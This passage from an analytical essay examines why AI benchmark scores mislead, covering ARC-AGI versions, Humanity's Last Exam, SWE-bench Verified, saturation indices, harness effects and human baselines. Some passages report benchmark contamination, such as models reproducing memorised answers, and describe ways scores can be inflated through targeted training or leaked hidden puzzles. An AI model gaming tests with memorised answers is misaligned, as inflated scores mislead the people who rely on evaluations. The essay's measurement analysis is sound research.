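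Scores would rise quickly, slow down in the low 80s and stop at 85%. Every new model would fail the same 15% of questions, which would look like a lasting weakness to anyone who saw only the scores. If the faulty questions cluster in certain subjects, models would seem to be weak in those subjects. When Zhai and colleagues corrected the exam, accuracy on the changed questions rose most in physics and in biology and medicine, where it had been especially low. A reader of the original scores could have concluded that models were particularly bad at those subjects.

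Progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed in much this way. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI published its audit, and this slowdown prompted OpenAI to ask whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. If nobody could solve the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%.

Models can score above such a ceiling, though, if they have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth about 6 percentage points on the full test. For one of them, the tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the description didn't call for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter. OpenAI then checked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for signs that they had seen the benchmark, and each could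 reproduce the original repair or details of the problem description for at least some tasks.

Contamination therefore raises scores on the same flawed questions that lower the score of a model that hasn't seen the answers. The answers to Humanity's Last Exam are public too, and a model that has memorized a wrong one gets credit for it. Models scored between 8% and 20% on the original versions of the questions that Zhai's team changed. Some of those points are legitimate, because repairs to the notation often left the answer unchanged. Others may have come from memorized answers or from making the same mistake as the question's writer, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell the three apart.

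## How does a series of new benchmarks make one weakness look permanent?

When somebody replaces a nearly saturated benchmark with a harder one, the best models start close to zero on it, and people report that score as the current state of AI. Someone who follows only benchmark launches will read each time that AI is failing, even if models improve the whole time.

Suppose a school replaces its maths test whenever most pupils can pass it. The first test covers addition, the second fractions and the third algebra. The class scores about 10% every September, when the new test comes in, and 90% by the following summer. A visitor who comes only in September could conclude that the pupils never learn any maths.

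### Low launch scores by design

A benchmark builder has little reason to publish a successor that current models already do well on. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between current AI and human-level intelligence as a moving target that requires new benchmark versions as AI advances. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe their method as repeatedly revising the benchmarks in response to progress. They quote Chollet's December 2024 criterion that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

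When designers keep only the tasks that current models fail, each new version of a benchmark should have a low score at launch until the designers run out of ideas. A low score is therefore good evidence that they could still find such tasks, but it doesn't show how hard the tasks were to find, so it is weak evidence that the weakness is as large as it was a year earlier. If models failed on 50 of a designer's first 100 ideas one year and on 5 of 100 the next, the weakness would have shrunk a great deal, but models could still score 1% on both benchmarks at launch. Designers could track this change by recording how many of their ideas current models already handled.

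The foundation had also started work on version 4 and had plans for version 5 by the time it launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, according to TBPN Digest (2026). It intended to release one version a year for the next two years if AI progress warranted it.

### ARC-AGI scores from 2020 to 2026

Scores on the first version rose slowly for years. Chollet and colleagues report that the winning contest entry solved 20% of the hidden puzzles in 2020, and that the best score was still about 34% in early 2024. Over the same period, developers scaled up their basic language models more than 10,000-fold. The best 2024 contest entry then reached 55.5%. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at an estimated cost of $200 per puzzle, and 88% at $20,000.

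The foundation released version 2 three months later. On 14 May 2025, o3 and o3-mini shared the best score on it, 3.0%. The same o3 model scored 53.0% on version 1. A journalist could have truthfully reported that day that a leading model solved more than half of the ARC-AGI puzzles or almost none of them, depending on the version.

Scores on version 2 rose much faster. By the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31%, and Chollet and colleagues had verified a score of 54% for the same model running in software from the company Poetiq that makes it check and revise its answers. The top reported score rose to 84.6% in February 2026 and 92.5% in July.

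When version 3 launched in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%. In July, ARC Prize reported a score of 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two results for OpenAI's new model. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, the minimal interface that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

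| Version | Early score | Later score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 20% (2020) | 76–88% (December 2024) | over four years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) | nine months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | just over five months |

The best score has risen on all three versions of the benchmark, more steeply each time. Tracking only the newest version, however, shows the best score climbing to 88%, dropping to 3%, climbing to about 85%, dropping to 0.5% and climbing again. The launch announcements alone show no progress. ARC Prize (2025) reported 0% for plain language models and single digits for reasoning systems, and a year later ARC Prize (2026) reported 0.26% for frontier AI and 100% for people.

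The three versions test different skills, but their shared name makes it easy to treat them as one test. Most puzzles in version 1 depend on a single rule, while version 2 combines several rules and version 3 requires a player to explore a game without instructions. When models scored 0.5% on the games in March 2026, the foundation was measuring a new skill, and the models could still solve the older puzzles as well as before.

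The second version was also harder for people. *ARC-AGI-3* gives average solving times of about 30 seconds for a version 1 puzzle and 300 seconds for a version 2 puzzle. Chollet and colleagues give a lower figure of 2.7 minutes for version 2, still more than five times the version 1 average. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles of version 1 scored 97% and 98%, whereas members of the public succeeded in only 66% of their attempts at version 2. ARC Prize's launch announcement had described the new puzzles as just as easy for people, relative to AI, as the old ones. The solving times and success rates suggest that part of o3's drop from 53% to 3% came from puzzles that were harder for everyone.

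An average member of the public would also score below the 100% that the foundation gives for people, because a task qualified if at least two people solved it.

Replacement doesn't explain every long run of low scores. Version 1 kept the same hidden puzzles from 2020 to 2024, and for most of that time the best systems solved no more than about a third of them. That is much stronger evidence of a lasting weakness than low scores at the launch of two different tests. As of March 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the latest language models without a reasoning step still did poorly on version 1.

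### Humanity's Last Exam since its launch

Humanity's Last Exam has had no numbered successors, so its scores are easier to compare over time. In early 2025, o1 led on the full exam with 8.0% and o3-mini led on the text-only questions with 13.4%. Gemini 3 Pro, released late that year, scored 40.4% on the text-only questions when Zhai and colleagues tested it. By September 2026, the best reported text-only score was 61.4%.

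Phan's team thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, so they evidently didn't see the low launch scores as a sign of a permanent limit. In Zhai's tests, the best late-2025 model fell about 10 points short of 50% on the original exam but scored 48.2% on the corrected edition, so wrong answer keys and garbled questions may explain most of the shortfall. The forecast was somewhat optimistic, but it was far closer than a prediction that scores would stay at their launch level.

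The score of 61.4% may also understate what the model can do. If the official answers to 15.4% of the questions are wrong and the model never matches a wrong one, it solved about 73% of the remaining questions.

AI developers also move on to newer tests. In November 2026, the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, listed the benchmarks in OpenAI's graphs for its newest models. They included Agents' Last Exam and Terminal-Bench-Science, but not Humanity's Last Exam or ARC-AGI-3. He added that companies choose such graphs partly to make their models look good. Once developers stop reporting scores on an old test, the low scores from its launch can remain better known than the later high ones.

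The same month, a team at Google published a test with the opposite aim from Humanity's Last Exam. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The team chose the original questions partly because it would be surprising if a leading model failed them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently on groups of four related questions.

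Most of that fall is expected under the stricter rule. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each of four questions correctly gets all four right about 89% of the time. The lower number may be more useful to someone who needs a dependable system, but it describes nearly the same performance as the higher one.

Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit everyday questions that "today's models still get wrong", to keep the test up to date. If Google adds many of these questions, scores will fall even if the models stay the same. Anyone who compares results from before and after the update would wrongly conclude that the models had got worse.

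### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text-based benchmarks, mostly drawn from the technical reports of major AI developers, to find out how common saturation is. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and the top score is close to the highest that seems achievable.

To measure this, they take the gap between the best model and the fifth best and divide it by the standard error of that gap, which is the size of difference that chance could easily produce. They then calculate:

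saturation index = exp(−(gap ÷ standard error)²)

The index is close to 1 when the top five models are almost tied and close to 0 when they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or more.

The index measures how closely the top scores cluster, wherever they are on the scale, so this result doesn't mean that models have solved nearly half of the benchmarks. If five models score between 0% and 2% on a new test of 100 questions, the index is about 0.82, although the models fail almost every question. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that low scores can cluster too, and they call a test "stagnated" if its top scores are tied but not near the ceiling. They add that in practice it is often hard to tell such a test from one whose top scores are tied near the ceiling.

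The count of saturated benchmarks also depends on how they estimate chance variation. To keep very large tests from dominating the results, they replace the number of questions with its square root, so a test with 2,500 questions is treated as if it had 50. Suppose the best model scores 90% on that test and the fifth best scores 88%. The index is then 0.90, which means very high saturation. With the ordinary standard error for 2,500 questions, it would be 0.006, which means almost none. The share of saturated benchmarks could therefore be considerably lower under another reasonable definition.

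Age predicted saturation only weakly. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend wasn't statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, but partly because the formula uses the standard error, which is smaller when there are more questions. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, but only eight of the benchmarks were private, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

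Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues suggest that expert and adversarial design may delay saturation. They cite ARC-AGI as one example, describing it as unsaturated despite years of exposure. Their paper is dated 20 February 2026. That month, the top reported score on ARC-AGI-2 reached 84.6%.

### Old failures cited as current ones

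Researchers can also make an old weakness look current by citing old results. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) defines "underclaiming" as making claims that imply the best AI systems are much less capable than they are.

His first example is a 2017 experiment by Jia and Liang, who added text to the passages in a reading test called SQuAD. The additions fooled the computer systems of the time but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the ordinary test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019, a newer model called XLNet-Base scored 69 on the same altered test, which cut the error in half. But researchers kept citing the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems", often without naming the systems tested.

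Careful analysis takes time, which is part of the problem. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers that analysed pretrained language models at a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. The median delay between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. At another conference later that year, it was two years.

This delay can distort a literature review. Reviewers read about the latest models' successes in recent announcements and about weaknesses in papers on older models. If they don't track which model each paper tested, they may attribute the old weaknesses to the new models. On one small test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, scored 96%.

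Bowman found papers that cited results on Adversarial NLI without mentioning that its writers had kept only statements that fooled a model. One of these papers used the results to claim that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences". A reader who doesn't know about the selection could conclude that the models can't handle negation at all, when they may handle it correctly in most statements.

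As in his talk, Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". This is hard to dispute for the model that the question writers were trying to fool and for its close relatives. But it is too strong for a later, unrelated model, whose score shows how many of the earlier model's failures it avoids. Bowman leaves open whether such tests can be used to compare models. His evidence about citations is also limited, because he sampled only ten papers to measure the delay at the first conference, and his examples of misleading citations don't show how common such citations are.

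Bowman thinks underclaiming can do practical harm. Suppose a hospital finds that a system summarizes patients' notes well. If researchers insist that the system can't understand language, the hospital's managers may ignore the same researchers' warning that it makes more mistakes with some groups of patients. Underclaiming also leaves people less prepared for the effects of more capable systems. Bowman doesn't excuse overclaiming either, which he considers common in company publicity and the media.

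Findings now go out of date much faster than the two to three years he measured. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* concluded that the two models failed in the games because they noticed what happened but couldn't build it into a "world model", a general understanding of how the game worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 worked out that one key rotated a container and later saw that another poured paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan to turn the container and then pour.

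Four months later, ARC Prize singled out Astra's ability to turn unfamiliar games into compact models of this kind. In its notes, Astra recorded the positions of objects, what each control did and the order of its planned moves. Both descriptions may be accurate, since they concern different AI systems. But anyone who cited the May analysis that autumn as evidence of a limitation of "today's AI" would have been wrong about at least one leading system.

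The foundation had also expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even in games it could finish. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

### Launch scores in the press

News reports tend to appear when a benchmark launches, when its scores are lowest. In 2025, eWeek covered the near-zero results on ARC-AGI-2 and reported that the human panel had vastly outperformed the AI systems. In March 2026, TBPN Digest concluded from scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 that there was "a long way to go". Less than six months later, Astra scored 62.7% on the same benchmark.

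Coverage of Humanity's Last Exam can give a similar impression. In *AI has passed the test but not the exam* (June 2026), Sandle introduced the exam by warning readers not to take high scores on established tests as a sign that machines are approaching human-level cognition. The warning is sensible, but the headline suggests a single exam that AI has yet to pass. The exam has no pass mark, and its builders published no human scores. Neither the headline nor its summary mentions that the organizers had removed questions that leading models answered correctly. A sentence about this filter would tell readers why scores started so much lower on this exam than on older ones.

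Articles about Astra differed in which of its two scores they put first. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, began with the lower, more comparable score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* began with 99.9% but later explained that the score dropped to 62.7% with the Standard harness.

Other outlets compared scores from different test setups. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely spread comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the Provider Adapter. TNW, a technology news site, admits that it made the same comparison in its launch coverage.

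### Rises that look too fast

A benchmark that first made AI look hopeless can later exaggerate its progress, as the comparison between Astra and Sol shows. Their published scores differ by 92 points, but the difference is 55 points when both models use the Standard harness. Astra leads Claude Opus 5, which held the best earlier score, by about 32 points.

How a model is run matters as much as which model is tested. With the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it did. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect for Sol, which scored higher when the software kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. Sol hadn't changed, so a chart that put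 its two scores on one line would wrongly suggest that the model had made a breakthrough.

The squared scoring formula for ARC-AGI-3 also makes late gains look larger than early ones. If a model halves its actions on a level from four times the human number to twice that number, its score rises from about 6% to 25%. Halving them again raises the score to 100%.

The filter can produce a similar acceleration on Humanity's Last Exam. In the invented pool of 10,000 questions, the last model gained far more on the filtered test than on the full pool. Scores on the exam's text-only questions rose from 13.4% to 61.4%, but models may likewise have improved much less on academic questions in general, since they already answered most questions on older academic tests correctly.

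Differences in cost can also mislead readers. The o3 preview that scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1 used about $20,000 of computing per puzzle, while the o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting. A reader who knew only the 88% in early 2025 would have overestimated what the public could soon use, and a reader who knew only o3's 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 a few months later would have underestimated the model.

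## When is the weakness real?

Apart from questions with wrong answer keys, every question a filter keeps is one that a model really failed. Suppose a builder keeps 200 sentences that one translation program got wrong, and nearly all of them contain double negatives. If ten unrelated programs also mistranslate them and most bilingual people don't, the programs really do have trouble with double negatives, however the builder found the sentences. The score doesn't measure how often this problem comes up in ordinary text.

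### The builders' case

The argument for the ARC-AGI tests starts from Chollet's definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under this definition, a program that has studied millions of games of Go may beat every human player and still not be very intelligent, because it may be poor at learning a new game.

A test of this kind of intelligence needs tasks that nobody can prepare for. Each ARC-AGI puzzle has its own rule and requires only basic concepts, which Chollet and colleagues say children typically acquire before age four. If untrained people can solve such a puzzle and a model trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime can't, the model seems to lack the ability to work out a new rule from a few examples, rather than knowledge.

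*ARC-AGI-3* defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Under this definition, any task that is easy for people and hard for AI shows something that AI still lacks, so the builders look for such tasks on purpose. On this view, the selection is not a flaw, because the benchmark is meant to find what AI lacks.

Scores on the first version support this argument. They stayed low while developers made basic language models thousands of times larger, then rose when reasoning models arrived. A collection of trick questions probably wouldn't have followed this pattern. The foundation also says that no other benchmark of the time showed the change precisely, though it is judging its own product.

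The case for Humanity's Last Exam is more modest. Leading models were already scoring near the maximum on older academic tests, and Phan and colleagues wanted to give scientists and policymakers a common reference point at the edge of expert knowledge. They say a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but not that a model could do research independently.

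Four checks can help to decide whether a low score on either test reveals a real and lasting weakness:

- Do models fail even if the builders didn't use them as filters?
- Do models also fail on fresh tasks of the same kind that nobody selected for difficulty?
- Do comparable people succeed on the same tasks?
- Do later models still fail if nobody has trained them for the test?

### Failures across different systems

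Humanity's Last Exam passes the check on models outside the filter, at least for early 2025, since those models scored between 3.0% and 13.4%.

ARC-AGI-2 was also hard for very different systems. Chollet and colleagues list results for May 2025 from seven systems, including several reasoning models, the search program Icecuber and a 2024 contest entry that adapts itself to each puzzle. These systems had scored between 17% and 56% on the first version, but none scored above 3.0% on the second. Systems that work so differently are unlikely to have failed because of one shared quirk.

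The models could still share a disadvantage. People see an ARC-AGI grid as a coloured picture, whereas language models usually receive it as lists of numbers. A hollow blue square stands out in the picture, but in the lists its sides are digits spread over several rows. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault argue in *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* that the puzzles depend heavily on human-like perception and sometimes on conventions, such as reading a legend from left to right. They think this problem is worse in ARC-AGI-2 because its designers chose the kinds of puzzle on which models do worst relative to people.

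Their main evidence is that ARC-AGI-2 scores match models' results on Starburst, their own reasoning game, less closely than the earlier scores did. They describe this evidence as anecdotal and have little data. If they are right, the models' failures were real but may have come more from trouble perceiving patterns in grids than from trouble reasoning about them.

### What one person can do and what most people do

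ARC Prize reports that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2. This was guaranteed because the builders removed every puzzle that fewer than two people had solved. The figure shows that each puzzle can be solved by some people, but not how well any one person would do.

Chollet and colleagues report that individuals succeeded in 75% of their attempts on the average puzzle. Across all attempts, they solved 66% of the test grids they tried (some puzzles have more than one).

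One likely reason for the difference is that some puzzles received more attempts than others. Suppose two people try one puzzle and both solve it, while ten people try another and five solve it. The two success rates average 75%, but only 7 of the 12 attempts (58%) succeeded.

The rule that at least two people must solve each puzzle also raises the average human success rate per puzzle. If only two people tried a puzzle, it stayed in the test only if both solved it, so every such puzzle has a success rate of 100%. Across all the candidate puzzles, including those the builders later dropped, people solved 62% of the test grids they tried. Selection can therefore raise people's scores, just as it lowers models' scores.

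Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault think even 66% is too high for typical people. Participants had limited time, and they earned a bonus for each puzzle they solved but lost nothing for a wrong answer, so they had a reason to skip puzzles that looked hard. The builders counted an attempt only if someone had viewed the puzzle for more than five seconds, so the results leave out quicker skips.

Some people do respond to this incentive by skipping. In the tests for ARC-AGI-3, which offered the same bonus, a few participants rushed through the games and abandoned the difficult ones, and the foundation excluded their sessions. But skipping probably didn't change the ARC-AGI-2 figures much. Anyone who looked at a puzzle for six seconds and moved on counted as a failure, which lowers the success rate. Chollet and colleagues report that most participants took the puzzles in order, as instructed, and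 that the median time spent on each test grid was 2.3 minutes.

A larger study of the first version shows how much the choice of human baseline matters. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 people online and gave most of them five random puzzles from the 800 public ones. About ten people tried each puzzle. The table shows the results on the 400 evaluation puzzles, which were harder than the 400 training puzzles.

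| Attempts allowed | Average success rate | Puzzles that at least one person solved |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| Two | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| Three | 64.2% | 98.8% |

On the training puzzles, the average after three attempts was 76.2%. At least one person solved 790 of the 800 puzzles.

The two columns differ so much because a group needs only one success. If one person in five can solve a puzzle, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten people will. The chance that at least two will, which would be enough for ARC-AGI-2, is 62%. A puzzle can therefore meet the builders' standard for "easy for humans" even though most people can't solve it.

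The averages are uncertain because about a quarter of the participants on the evaluation puzzles left before finishing. LeGris and colleagues calculate that the average after three attempts would be 55.9% if these participants had failed all their remaining puzzles and 68.9% if they had solved them all, though they consider both extremes unrealistic. Individuals also varied widely, with 34% solving every evaluation puzzle they tried and 17% solving none.

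A model's score is the success rate of one system, so the fair comparison is with the average person given the same number of attempts. A program built on GPT-4o solved 42.0% of the evaluation puzzles in two attempts, which was 18 points below the average person and 56 points below people as a group. The real gap with the average person may have been smaller than 18 points, because people learned whether their first answer was right before trying again.

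When researchers compare AI with the combined results of several people, they should combine the AI systems' results too. In the 2020 contest, the winning entry solved 20% of the hidden puzzles and all the entries combined solved 49%, while the two people who tried the puzzles solved 100% between them. Combining the entries reduced the gap from 80 percentage points to 51, but the gap was still large and real.

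Correcting the human figure also leaves most of ARC-AGI-2's original gap in place. In May 2025, the best models scored 3.0%, compared with an average of 66% or 75% for the people in the study. The correction matters more for later models. The top reported score in February 2026 was 84.6%, which is higher than either human average, so the best system was probably ahead of the average participant. Comparing that score with 100% would suggest that AI was still behind people.

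### Experts outside their own field

Nobody can make the same correction for Humanity's Last Exam, because Phan and colleagues report no human scores. Experts checked samples of the official answers, but that doesn't show how well they would have done without seeing those answers.

A rough calculation suggests that a single expert would do badly. Suppose the 2,500 questions are spread evenly over 100 subjects, and a specialist solves 20 of the 25 in her own. She scores 0.8% if she leaves the rest blank, or about 5.6% at best if she guesses on the multiple-choice questions, which is still less than o1 scored at launch. Real specialists would do somewhat better because they know something about neighbouring fields, and a mathematician would have an advantage because the exam emphasizes mathematics. Still, o1 may already have known more of the answers than most of the people who wrote the questions.

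Comparing one model with a thousand specialists can still make sense. A university deciding whether a model could replace advice from all its departments would want to compare it with the combined staff. But "below the level of human experts" suggests a comparison with one expert at a time. To test that claim, the organizers could give the chemistry questions, without the answers, to chemists who hadn't written any of the benchmark's questions, and compare their score with a model's on the same questions. They could do the same in each of the larger subjects.

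### New puzzles that nobody filtered

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, came close to testing models on fresh, unselected ARC-AGI puzzles. They wrote 50 new puzzles on themes such as falling objects, symmetry and finding paths. They showed each puzzle to colleagues, usually two or three, and kept it if at least one solved it. They don't describe removing puzzles that models could solve.

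They then ran five models on the new puzzles and on the 400 public training puzzles from the first version of ARC-AGI. Models had one attempt at each puzzle, and the researchers ran everything twice. They also tested whether a model could use a rule in five other ways:

- write a program that applies the rule
- judge whether five pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
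- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

Each exercise used the same examples in a separate conversation. The last two columns of the table show how often a model passed all five.

| Model | Solved, public puzzles | Solved, new puzzles | All five exercises, public puzzles | All five exercises, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 45.0% | 58.2% | 4.0% |
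| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 64.0% | 37.6% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 31.0% | 46.6% | 6.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 24.0% | 20.6% | 1.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 17.0% | 38.6% | 2.0% |

Every model did much worse on the new puzzles. The models may have benefited from training on the public puzzles, available since 2019. According to Beger and colleagues, developers reportedly used the public puzzles to train Claude Opus 4.6 and o3, GPT-5.4's predecessor.

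The new puzzles may also be harder. Beger and colleagues judge their difficulty to be between that of the first and second versions of ARC-AGI, but they didn't test the puzzles on outside volunteers. If typical people's scores would also fall from 76% on the public puzzles to 40% on the new ones, difficulty alone could explain much of the models' drop.

The differences between models suggest that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.4 were within 5 points of each other on the public puzzles, but they ranged from 31% to 64% on the new ones. Some of them may have relied more on familiar patterns. The gap may also reflect longer reasoning, since Claude used about twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the other two on the new puzzles. The researchers mostly used settings that limit reasoning, and the other models might have done better if allowed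 to reason more. With only 50 puzzles, each score could be off by more than 10 points.

The scores for passing all five exercises are lower, at 1% to 8%, partly because requiring several successes at once lowers any score, as it did on Humanity's First Exam. The models tended to pass or fail several exercises on the same puzzle, so they passed all five more often than they would have if their results on each exercise were independent.

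The results also vary from run to run. GPT-5.4 passed all five exercises on 185 public puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. In a follow-up on 20 puzzles where it had passed all five, GPT-5.4 failed at least one exercise in 25.5% of trials. When it repeated a single exercise five times instead, it failed at least once in 20.2% of trials. Most of the failures across the five exercises could therefore have come from ordinary inconsistency, and a smaller part from the different ways of using the rule.

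Beger and colleagues also looked at puzzles for which a model had written a correct program. When the model got another exercise on the same puzzle wrong, its answer usually contradicted its own program. This is almost bound to happen, because a wrong answer will normally contradict a correct program.

A more informative measure is how often models wrote a correct program but then failed to make up a valid new pair. The paper's counts imply that this happened after 16% of correct programs on the public puzzles and 40% on the new ones. A person who could write the program would probably find it easy to make up a new pair. But the model couldn't see its program in the second conversation and had to work out the rule again, which may have caused some of these failures.

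Beger and colleagues report no human scores for the five exercises. Writing a correct program would be difficult for most people, including many who can solve the puzzle by eye. The study is good evidence that the models were inconsistent, but it doesn't show that they were less consistent than people.

Phan and colleagues don't report a comparable test for Humanity's Last Exam, in which new experts would write questions without seeing any model's answers. They keep a private set of questions, which Scale AI describes as equal to the public set in quality and difficulty. But the organizers filtered the private questions in the same way as the public ones, so a low score on them wouldn't show how models do on questions that weren't filtered.

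### Why later scores rose

Scores on both benchmarks have risen a great deal since launch. The obvious explanation is that models gained the abilities they had lacked, but developers could also have trained them for the tests, questions could have leaked, or people could have written software to make up for the models' weaknesses.

*ARC-AGI-3* explains how the first of these could work even when the test puzzles stay secret. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles like the public ones and solve them, uses a program to check the solutions, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles. A secret test puzzle would then probably resemble something from training, leaving the model much less to work out for itself.

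The foundation believes something like this has happened with leading models on both earlier versions, by accident or on purpose. As evidence, Chollet and colleagues write in their report on the 2025 contest that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a puzzle. These are the standard ARC-AGI colours, but the instructions hadn't mentioned colours or named the test.

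This shows that the model had seen ARC-AGI material, which isn't surprising, since the builders publish training puzzles for developers. It doesn't show that Google trained the model on millions of imitations, or that the exposure raised its score by much. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure the effect. They also think reasoning models have made genuine progress and can adapt to tasks somewhat outside their training.

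The contest itself provides better evidence that targeted training can work. The winning team, NVARC, trained a small model on large numbers of artificial puzzles and trained it further during the test. It scored 24% on the private puzzles. An even smaller system, the Tiny Recursive Model, has 7 million parameters, far too few for a general-purpose language model. It scored 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, where it beat o3's score from that May. Nobody would call it more generally intelligent than o3, so a system can evidently become fairly good at these puzzles without becoming good at much else.

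If a specialized program can do well on the puzzles, a high score is weak evidence of general intelligence, and a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks it. A model that scores low may only lack practice with this kind of puzzle.

Leaks could also have raised scores. The four contests on the first version of ARC-AGI, from 2020 to 2024, all used the same 100 hidden puzzles, and the organizers returned an estimated 10,000 scores to entrants. Each time a team submits two versions of a program and keeps the better one, it learns a little about the hidden puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 limits this risk by using separate puzzles for commercial models and for the final contest scores. Companies still receive the puzzles for commercial models when ARC Prize tests their models over the internet.

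Humanity's Last Exam has public questions, which models are more likely to have already seen. Its private questions could help measure the effect of this exposure. If a model scored 60% on the public questions and 45% on the private ones, exposure would probably explain most of the 15-point gap. Publishing both scores for each leading model would show how much of the rise in scores since launch comes from familiarity with the questions.

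The effect of added software is easier to measure, because researchers can run the same model with and without it. Poetiq's checking software added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2, but it raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. The extra points show that some of the model's failures were avoidable, not that the model itself improved. The score without the software is the one to use for studying the model's own ability, though somebody who wants the puzzles solved might not care whether the checking happens inside the model.

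Beger's new puzzles provide some evidence against the strongest form of the sceptic's argument, that models had only memorized the public puzzles. If that were true, they should have failed almost all the new ones, but Claude solved 64% of them. The best systems of early 2024 solved about 34% of the hidden puzzles in the first version, which were probably easier. Training on millions of imitations could still have helped with new puzzles in the same format. To distinguish this effect from a general improvement in learning, researchers would need tasks in an unfamiliar format and a record of what each developer had trained on.

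ARC-AGI-3's game format was unfamiliar when it launched, and the best models scored below 1%. Their skill with grid puzzles hadn't carried over to the games, at least under the official conditions and scoring rule. Six months later, a newer model scored 62.7%. That rise could reflect a more general ability to learn or training on similar games, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Which claims hold up

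The best-supported claim is that AI systems in the spring of 2025 were much worse than ordinary people at grid puzzles that combine several rules. Very different systems failed, the builders report no filtering against language models, and paid volunteers succeeded in about two of every three attempts. But by February 2026, the best system scored above the average participant, so it would be wrong to say that AI can't solve such puzzles. The evidence doesn't settle whether the early failures came from poor reasoning, poor perception of grids or a lack of practice.

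In early 2025, even models that the organizers hadn't used to filter the questions failed most of Humanity's Last Exam. We would still need exam scores from individual experts to tell whether those models knew less than a human expert, and an unfiltered sample of expert questions to tell whether they were bad at such questions in general.

The 2026 results on new puzzles support a narrower claim, that more recent models using little reasoning often solve a familiar type of puzzle but fail when they have to use its rule in another way. This is a weakness compared with people only if people would do better on the same five exercises.

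## How can a score be corrected for the way the test was built?

The most direct correction is to save a random sample of the questions that the filter removes and test new models on those too. In the invented pool of 10,000 questions, the four-failure filter keeps about 1,110 and removes about 8,890. If the builder publishes the 1,110 and also saves a random 889 of the removed questions, each saved question represents ten removed ones.

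The first successor gets about 242 of the kept questions right, or 21.8%, which is the score a reader would normally see. It also gets about 820 of the 889 saved questions right. Counting each of those ten times gives 8,200, so the estimated total is 8,442 right answers out of 10,000, or 84.4%, which is the model's true score on the pool.

The same calculation in general form is:

pool score = share kept × score on kept questions + share removed × score on the sample

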